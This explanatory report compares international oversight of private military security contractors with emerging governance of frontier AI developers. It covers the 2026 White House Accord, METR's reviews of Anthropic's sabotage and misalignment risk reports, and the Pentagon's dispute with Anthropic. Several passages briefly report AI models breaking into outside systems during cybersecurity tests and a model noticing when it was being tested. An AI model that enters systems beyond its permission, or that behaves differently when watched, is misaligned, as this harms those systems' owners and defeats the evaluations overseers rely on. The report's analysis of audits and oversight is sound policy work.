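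Support from the major powers has since weakened. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, but China did not endorse the second. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

At the first summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The declaration covers testing throughout a system's life, documentation of its design and data, and safeguards in case it fails. An early version also committed states to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage when it revised the text in November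 2023.

If the declaration's standards on data and testing had been applied properly, somebody might have asked before the Minab strike whether Maven was working from old records. But the declaration has no procedure for investigating a failure, and its other supporters cannot require the Pentagon to publish its findings.

The UN has become more involved too. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, which invited governments, companies and scientists to submit their views. Afina and Persi Paoli welcome such invitations, but point out that many technical experts never hear of them and that nobody can tell how much the submissions influence the final reports. Governments held further exchanges in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats these as an additional forum for discussing international norms.

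A UN group of government experts has held separate talks on autonomous weapons since late 2016. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which states adopted in 2019, and in May 2025 it was still negotiating a "rolling text" of provisional agreements. These talks would not cover a system like Maven if an officer chose the targets, because the weapon would not be autonomous.

All these texts are mainly about how armed forces use AI. Afina and Persi Paoli complain that initiatives in this field consistently fail to specify how states would carry them out. The Montreux Document is more useful in that respect, because an official hiring a security company can use its list to check the company's record, training and complaints procedure. Officials do not yet have a comparable list of questions to ask a frontier developer before buying a model.

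### What an AI version could restate

A "Montreux Document for AI developers" would have to begin with existing international law. Plenty of that law applies to military use, but hardly any applies to training a dangerous model.

| Situation | Existing international law | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a model to help choose targets | Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military | How much an officer must check before accepting a recommendation |
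| A company runs a cyber operation for a state | The state is responsible if it gave the instructions or had effective control | Whether a broadly worded contract counts as an instruction |
| Somebody attacks a foreign country with a model hosted in the developer's home state | A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state | What the state must do to find out about misuse |
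| A model helps somebody to make a biological weapon | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must prevent anyone on their territory from developing one | Whether they must require safeguards in models |
| A company trains a dangerous model and keeps it | No specific rule | Almost everything |

The first two situations suit the Montreux method well. Governments could agree, for instance, that an officer who has only seconds to consider a recommendation has not taken the precautions the law requires. They could also agree that a state remains responsible for a strike when a supplier's engineers operate the system on its instructions. Many states must already review new weapons before using them. A restatement could make clear that this duty covers software that recommends targets, and that a major update to the model requires another review.

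The duty of due diligence might help with the third and fourth situations. It dates back at least to 1925, when an international commission held Mexico liable because its authorities had failed to pursue the murderer of an American named Janes, although the government had no part in the killing. The *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* cites the case to explain how a state can be at fault over a private crime. By analogy, the United States might be liable if it knew that criminals were using an American company's model to attack British hospitals and did nothing.

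Due diligence is much less help before any harm has happened. It requires a reasonable effort, and governments have not agreed on what that means when a company holds a model that could disable a foreign power grid. They have not settled whether the home state must warn other countries that the model exists or make the company protect the model's weights from theft. There is a good case for both duties, but including them in Part One would present new law as existing law. The governments at Montreux would not even write "due diligence" into their statements, although the principle was well established, so they are unlikely to be bolder about AI.

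The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI partly addresses private companies, but it exempts national defence and lets each member decide how to deal with private developers. A version of the Montreux Document for frontier models would therefore consist mostly of good practices, which could come from the European Union's and California's rules, such as those on testing models and reporting serious incidents. Governments could start using such a list quickly. But if one of them ignored it, the others could not point to an underlying legal duty, whereas they can with the Montreux Document.

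The text would also need a fourth state role, for the state that hosts the computers. A developer based in California might train a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and sell it to a ministry in Japan. The Emirates would be neither the client nor the developer's home, and the harm might happen somewhere else. But Emirati officials could inspect the data centre or cut off its power, so the host state should have duties of its own.

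Such a text would need the agreement of only a few governments to matter. The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading developers, and a handful of other countries supply the chips or host large data centres. Both powers endorsed the Montreux Document, which required little of them. They also reached a narrow agreement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Persuading the two countries to accept standards for their own laboratories would be harder, because each would suspect the other of ignoring the standards.

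Any similar document on AI would need a fixed date for revision, because the technology changes quickly. The governments at Montreux said they were ready to revise their document if necessary, but its wording has not changed since they agreed on it in 2008. That has done little harm, because the work of guarding a convoy has not changed much since then.

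## Codes of conduct, certification and outside audits

The Montreux Document is for governments, so security companies cannot join it. According to the Stimson Center, the industry therefore asked Switzerland for a mechanism that would hold companies directly accountable. Work began in January 2009, and the first companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the ICoC, or "the Code") in November 2010. Its 70 provisions limit when guards may use force or detain people, prohibit torture and gender-based violence, and require companies to report incidents and handle complaints. The Code applies where war, unrest or disaster has left the government barely able to enforce the law.

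AI developers have begun to take similar steps. They made voluntary promises in 2023 and 2024, and in September 2026 six companies told President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, which the security industry has had for more than a decade.

### Signing and joining

Signing the Code was easy, and no outside body checked whether companies complied with it. Fifty-eight companies signed at first, 659 had signed by June 2013, and the total eventually passed 700.

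The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) started work in September 2013 to do that checking. It had 113 member companies in October 2022 and 142 a year later, about a fifth of the number that had signed the Code.

Companies that join pay a joining fee and annual dues, report on themselves every year and accept monitoring. Those that want full membership must also pay for an outside audit. A company that had signed mainly to impress clients had little reason to continue once clients began asking for membership instead. Other signatories probably closed or merged as American forces left Iraq and demand for their work fell. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

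The drop is less damaging to the Code than it looks, because 700 signatures were never good evidence of how guards behaved. ICoCA no longer recognises companies that only signed, and amendments in December 2021 removed references to them from the Code.

### One company's route through the system

Suppose a company that guards aid agencies' compounds in Somalia joins ICoCA in 2027. As an affiliate, it would have to follow the Code and keep improving, but would not have to seek certification. As a member, it would have to obtain a certificate by the end of the third year after joining, 31 December 2030.

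The certificate shows that the company's management system meets a published standard. A management system is a company's written policies and routines for matters such as how it vets recruits, who may issue a rifle and what happens after a guard fires one. The first such standard for security companies, PSC.1, appeared in the United States in 2012. A committee of more than two hundred people from 26 countries wrote it, turning the Code's principles into requirements an auditor could check. ISO 18788, published in 2015, is the international version.

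The company chooses and pays its certification firm. A national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the certification firm is competent. The auditors first read the company's policies, then visit its offices and usually some of its sites, where they interview staff and look at a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

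ICoCA also checks companies itself. Each company sends it an annual self-assessment, and ICoCA comments on it and helps plan improvements in the weakest areas. ICoCA also monitors companies from Geneva and by visiting the places where they work. These visits can reveal problems that an audit of the head office would miss, such as guards who have never heard of the complaints procedure.

Suppose a guard beats a man at the gate of one of the compounds. The man can complain to ICoCA, as can anyone else with reason to believe that someone has broken the Code or is about to. A committee of board members handles the complaint. Since a beating may be a crime, ICoCA first works out which country has jurisdiction and may report the case to the authorities there. It then waits for the board to decide before going further.

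ICoCA can suspend or expel the company, or press it to correct what went wrong. But it cannot order the company to pay the man, because it has no binding way to settle disputes. Lubin (2025) describes expulsion as ICoCA's core sanction and points out that it works only if governments make membership a condition of their contracts. Several governments and the United Nations require it for some security work.

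### A board that no group controls

ICoCA's members are companies, governments and civil society organisations such as human rights groups. In October 2023 they included seven governments (Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States) and 55 civil society organisations. Each of the three groups has four of the board's twelve seats.

The board tries to agree by consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs at least eight votes in favour, including at least two from each group. Companies and governments therefore cannot pass a decision without two civil society votes, even if all eight of their own representatives agree. But any three representatives from the same group can block a decision.

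The Stimson Center thinks the rule encouraged compromise, and says votes were very rare. The rule has an obvious drawback when the board considers punishing a company, since three of the four industry representatives could block the decision to protect a fellow member. They might have good reasons not to, because a scandal at one company makes membership less valuable for all of them, but the rule still gives a company's competitors and friends a veto that a court would not allow.

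The board's composition also gives ICoCA some independence from the industry whose dues help fund it. ICoCA receives additional money from the American, British, Swedish and Swiss governments.

### Thirty-three complaints

Between 2015 and February 2024, people filed 33 complaints against ICoCA companies, and ICoCA found that six companies had broken the Code, according to the latest totals in the Stimson Center's study. The study also cites ICoCA's website for 22 complaints and 22 reported incidents in the previous twelve months. If both complaint totals were counted the same way, only 11 complaints were filed before those twelve months.

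The Stimson Center takes the increase as a sign that more people know about the procedure and use it. That is plausible, and it implies that the earlier figures were too low to be a useful measure of conduct. To complain, the man at the gate in Somalia would have to know which company employed the guard, that the company belonged to an association in Geneva, and that the association accepted complaints from outsiders. He might also be afraid of the guard. With more than a hundred companies working in dangerous places, the industry probably gave people good reason to complain more than once or twice a year.

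### What a certificate proves

The most common criticism of certification is that the company being audited pays the auditor. A certification firm that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but a public regulator inspects them and investors can sue them when they miss a fraud. A civilian in Somalia who is harmed by a certified contractor has no realistic way to sue the certification firm.

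A second problem is that the audit mainly covers the company's procedures, not what its guards do. An auditor can confirm that the company has a rule on warning shots, that its guards attended a class on the rule and that it files reports on shootings. These checks don't show whether guards obey the rule on an empty road at night, or whether every shooting is reported.

Certification failed particularly badly in the clothing industry. In August 2012 a factory in Karachi received a certificate under a well-known labour standard that covers fire safety. A fire there the following month killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors.

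In *Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt ask whether certification effectively ensures that security companies respect human rights. They saw some potential in it, but worried about whether auditors knew enough about human rights, as opposed to management systems, and about how little the public can learn from the process. A client can see that a company has a certificate, but usually not what the auditors found.

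Checking paperwork can still prevent harm. If a competent auditor had asked three of Fluor's supervisors at Bagram who was responsible for escorting Afghan workers, they would have given different answers. Certification is probably best at catching this kind of confusion over responsibility, and worst at catching a company that knows what its guards are doing and hides it.

ICoCA also has difficulty overcoming that kind of secrecy. Lubin notes that it has no subpoena power, so it cannot legally force anyone to hand over documents or testify. Companies promise in the Code to cooperate in good faith with official investigations. A company that refused to cooperate with ICoCA itself would risk expulsion, but it might prefer expulsion to handing over seriously damaging documents.

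### Extending the Code to design

The Code was written with armed guards in mind, but some security companies now sell facial recognition, drones and software that predicts crime. ICoCA's strategic plan for 2024–30 includes adding human rights standards for new technology to the Code. Lubin argues that adding them would require changing when the Code's duties begin.

Article 25 requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or the laws of war. Lubin objects that this covers only how people use a product, when its makers have already made many of the important decisions. Suppose a company sells a camera system that identifies wanted men at a checkpoint. Its engineers decided how strong a match must be to trigger an alarm, whose faces to train the system on and whether it records its errors. Guards could then detain the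 wrong man while following every rule in the Code.

Lubin proposes applying the Code to how companies conceive, develop and train such a system, as well as how they sell it. Lubin finds a starting point in the existing Article 25, which also says that goods and services must not be "derived from" violations. That wording might cover a model trained on unlawfully gathered data, and the remedy could be to make the company delete the model.

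The general argument is convincing, because a guard at a checkpoint cannot correct a badly chosen threshold. The reading of "derived from" is less convincing, and companies that signed up to rules about guarding would probably contest it. ICoCA would also need different staff, because someone who can tell whether guards understand the rules on force may not know how to examine a training dataset. And the Code binds only companies that join, which so far are security companies. Unless the developer of the underlying model joined too, ICoCA could ask the company selling the cameras only for information that the developer had chosen to share with that company.

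### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the industry's first joint promises to the American government. Eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed to eight commitments, including having outsiders test their models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do.

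Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to do so from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

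The study could give credit only for what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security for its weights could still score zero if it preferred not to describe that security. The scores measure how much an outsider can verify, which was almost nothing for the most dangerous kind of theft.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was supposed to state which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025 the research organisation METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Many of them had kept their promise to publish, though each company had set its own limits.

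That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises. In the security industry, a committee could have considered the complaint and reached a finding. The Seoul commitments had no such committee, so the dispute ended there.

### The White House Accord

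President Trump responded to the break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI), which he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

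1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

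Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements replace xAI with SpaceX, which had taken it over. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments and host other developers' models, are not among the six.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

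The Accord had no dates either until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
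| A public timetable for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which a committee of independent directors checks whether the company is keeping to the Accord (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The last promise is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by then. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

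A security company's auditor checks it against an existing external standard, PSC.1 or ISO 18788. Oddly, the AI companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, and those standards are internal. An auditor could find that a company fully met its own standards without judging whether they were any good.

The Accord might nonetheless have prevented some of the incidents that led to it. A team assigned to check the controls would have had a fair chance of finding the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's cases, which was much like the confusion over escorts at Bagram.

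Internal teams are less useful when managers already know about a problem. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer is meant for that situation, since the board can overrule executives. It should work better at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so directors keep their seats only as long as he wants them to.

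### What an outside reviewer could establish

For about a year before the Accord, Anthropic had been letting METR, an outside group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examine its safety claims. METR depends on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of its models sabotaging important work was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help.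 METR looked at two versions of Anthropic's report and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and again saw non-public material.

Other developers have tried something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might start operating outside human control. The summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Security auditors could usefully copy this practice, because such a statement lets a reader judge a redacted document without seeing the secrets.

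The most informative review was METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had published the 186-page risk report in August. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's review dealt with the first threat. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

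METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This is a bit like finding a security company safe because its guards have no ammunition. The finding may be correct, but it provides little information about the guards and no longer holds once somebody gives them ammunition. Anthropic released more capable models in November, so a three-year certificate would make no sense for this kind of conclusion.

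The review also showed why access to secret material is useful. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn the public about this, although it could not show them the examples.

METR could not rule out misalignment, and no auditor could have done so with existing methods, even with the company's full cooperation. It saw what Anthropic agreed to show it and had no power to demand more. Anthropic had no obligation to act on the criticism or to invite METR back.

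### The two systems compared

| | Security companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company, from accredited certification firms | The company, with no accreditation |
| Access | Records, staff and some sites, plus ICoCA's field visits | Whatever the company agrees to share |
| Standard | PSC.1 or ISO 18788, which anyone can obtain | Each company's own, due by 31 January 2027 |
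| Complaints | Open to anyone harmed and to anyone who suspects a violation | No procedure |
| Sanctions | Suspension or expulsion | None in the Accord |

The system of codes, certification and audits for AI developers is weaker than the one for military contractors on nearly every point, but it is also much newer. ICoCA was founded almost three years after companies signed the Code.

Both systems let the company choose its auditor, and good evidence suggests that this matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to pay auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80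 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

AI developers could adopt the same arrangement by paying into a fund that an independent body controls. They need it more than security companies do, because an auditor with six possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them, and many people qualified for the work have worked for a developer or hope to. METR avoids the problem of fees, but a charity may not be able to examine every new model from six companies.

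An AI auditor could have access to much better evidence than an auditor of private security guards. Nobody keeps a full record of what happens at a checkpoint, whereas a developer can store every instruction its model received and every action it took. But the developer decides whether auditors may read those records, and it will worry about customers' privacy and its own secrets.

Guards behave better when an inspector is watching, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had occasionally said during safety tests that it was being tested. Auditors of both military contractors and AI developers therefore learn more from records of ordinary work than from scheduled inspections.

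The American government has also chosen not to publish a standard. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the framework for reviewing frontier models was secret and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. A small company cannot prepare for a test whose rules only its larger rivals have seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the rules fairly. A few details should probably stay secret, such as which questions officials use to test models for knowledge of biological weapons.

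The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could start from this text. If they instead write their own standards in private, those standards will have had far less outside scrutiny than PSC.1 did.

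A complaints procedure for AI would have to differ from ICoCA's. Most people who complain about a guard have seen or suffered misconduct, but the worst risks from a frontier model may have no victims until it is too late to prevent the harm. The people best placed to complain are therefore the developer's own staff, as the warnings inside OpenAI suggest. They would need a way to reach the auditor or the board committee without going through their managers, and protection from dismissal for doing so. Companies whose networks a model had entered should be able to use the same procedure.

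Sanctions are the hardest part to copy. ICoCA can expel a company, but the Accord has no association that could do the same. The task force that oversees the Accord is also an odd choice for a disciplinary body, because its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and the intelligence agencies are eager users of these models.

The US Federal Trade Commission might be able to penalize a developer that announced an independent audit and never held one. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. But the promise would have to be specific, because a company that has promised only "minimum internal standards" can set the minimum itself.

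## The government as customer

Expulsion from ICoCA hurts a security company mainly because some governments hire only members. Governments can also set their own rules for a contractor's conduct without a new law or treaty, by writing them into the contract and stopping payment if the company breaks them.

After the Nisour Square shooting in 2007, the United States relied heavily on its power as a customer to restrain military contractors. In 2026 the Pentagon instead used that power against Anthropic to remove limits the company had put on its own product.

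### How a contract regulates a company

Before the State Department hires a company to guard an embassy, it can require a recognised certificate, a clean record and background checks on every guard. The contract can oblige the company to report every shot its guards fire and to let officials visit the site, read training records and interview staff. If the company performs badly, the department can withhold payment, have a guard sent home, decline to renew the contract or end it early.

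The most severe measure is debarment, which bars a company from contracts across the federal government, usually for no more than three years. Officials can also suspend a company while they investigate. Under American procurement rules, both measures exist to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them, and the company gets notice and a chance to reply. An agency can still hire a debarred company if it has a compelling reason.

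The government can impose contract terms on a British company with Nepalese guards in Kabul as easily as on an American one, and it can require the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. It also has people nearby who can see whether the company complies. But the contract protects the government, and a bystander shot by a guard usually cannot sue to enforce it. The government may also overlook a violation that causes it no trouble.

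### What the United States changed after 2007

In October 2007 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered federal agents to ride with Blackwater's convoys in Baghdad. She also ordered cameras for the vehicles and recordings of the guards' radio traffic. Two months later the State and Defense Departments agreed on common rules for guards in Iraq, including when they could fire and how officials would investigate shootings.

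The military took more control of where guards went. Security companies had previously chosen whether to share their routes with a coordination centre that Aegis ran. Now the military's contractors had to send their plans in advance to operations cells, which could warn them about fighting and tell local commanders that armed civilians were on the way. A federal agent in one of the vehicles might have stopped Blackwater's team leader from going to Nisour Square against orders, which better planning alone would not have done.

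A law of January 2008 required the Pentagon to make rules for security companies in war zones. The companies had to register their guards, weapons and armoured vehicles, and report whenever a guard fired a weapon or an incident caused death, injury or damage. The same law called for agencies to share a database of contracts and contractor staff, and they chose a Pentagon system called SPOT. SPOT also produced the letters that contractors needed to get onto military bases. Companies therefore had a practical reason to register people who lived on the bases, but much less reason to register local staff who did not.

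Certification came later, after Congress told the Pentagon in 2011 to adopt standards for security companies. PSC.1 appeared the following year, and the Pentagon then wrote it into its contracts. The Pentagon's standard clause now requires companies guarding people or property abroad to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788, and companies usually prove compliance with an outside certificate.

The State Department made ICoCA membership a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats, though the Pentagon does not require it. The Swiss government and the British Foreign Office also expect it from companies they hire to work in dangerous places. The United Nations' 2012 guidelines on armed guards allowed agencies throughout its security system to select only companies that had committed to the industry code.

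### What the inspectors found

Movement control seems to have worked fairly well. The special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction reported in 2009 that field commanders saw an improvement. But his office found gaps in how agencies recorded and followed up serious incidents. In 2011, as American troops prepared to leave Iraq, it found that nobody had decided who would take over the military's part in monitoring such incidents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found that SPOT's records were incomplete, especially for local workers.

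The contract to guard the US embassy in Kabul was a clearer failure of enforcement. ArmorGroup North America began the work in 2007. The State Department repeatedly warned the company about problems including too few guards and poor English, and threatened in 2008 to end the contract, but renewed it in 2009. That September the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published photographs of guards at drunken and humiliating parties. The department's inspector general later found that the company could not account for 101 government weapons. The department chose another company to take over, but it was not ready in time, so ArmorGroup continued to guard the embassy.

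The Wartime Contracting Commission estimated in 2011 that waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion. It thought agencies used suspension and debarment too little, and recommended that officials explain in writing whenever they decided against a proposed debarment. It also wanted contractors to accept the jurisdiction of American civil courts as a condition of winning work. Even with no change to the law on contractors' immunity, that would have given some foreign victims a better chance of suing.

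### A buyer that cannot leave

Officials were often lenient with Blackwater because they needed the company. In August 2007, a few weeks before the Nisour Square shooting, a State Department investigator named Jean Richter went to Baghdad to review Blackwater's work. According to Richter's account, which the New York Times reported in 2014, Blackwater's manager there threatened to kill him. Embassy officials took the company's side and told Richter and a colleague to leave the country.

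The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract in April 2008, seven months after the Nisour Square shooting. Patrick Kennedy, a senior official, told The New York Times, "If the contractors were removed, we would have to leave Iraq". The department replaced Blackwater in Baghdad only after Iraq refused the company a licence in 2009, and no agency ever debarred it. The new contractor, Triple Canopy, hired many of the same guards.

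A company this hard to replace has some power over its customer. It can resist an inspection or ask for more money, and the official who signed the contract may not want to admit that signing it was a mistake. Buyers can avoid the problem by keeping a second supplier ready, though that costs money even in years when they do not need one.

The Pentagon had similarly let itself depend on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer might fall behind its rivals. According to Vincent, the Pentagon had by then moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, six months after it ordered Anthropic's products removed.

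### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits when it hired the company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of checks. The company's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years.

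Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

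In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

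Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits on different grounds. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself and that a mistake could be very serious. He objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law had not anticipated what AI could do.

Toh and Ayoub (2026) give an example of this second problem in *The Business of Military AI*. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. Toh and Ayoub argue that much of the information the military buys this way should require a warrant. Analysts would struggle to examine millions of people's movements by hand, but a model could do it easily. A promise to obey the law therefore offers little protection if the law lets the government buy the data.

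### Threats and blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government's other suppliers. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

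The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

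The government's response went well beyond ending the contract:

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at departments such as the Pentagon |
| 27 February | Hegseth forbids anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic |
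| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The bans covered agencies with no military role, such as the one that oversees housing finance. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, although he had just called the company a security risk. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

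The government's main justification was a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

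Michael also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company when they needed an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But the Pentagon could avoid the problem by using a different product for anything that needed an exception.

### OpenAI's terms

Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Strategist found it confusing that OpenAI claimed the same safeguards that the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic.

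OpenAI's published contract wording explains much of the difference. The company accepted all lawful uses. The contract said the military would not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, the company announced additional wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept the right to run its own safety software.

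These terms mostly held the Pentagon to rules it already had, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some things that might be legal. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that the OpenAI arrangement was "safety theater". However, he was judging a competitor's contract, and OpenAI's software might stop some misuse that a contract clause would not. Outsiders cannot compare the two approaches properly without seeing the full contracts and how the safeguards work on a classified network.

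### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She ruled against them on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September.

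| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
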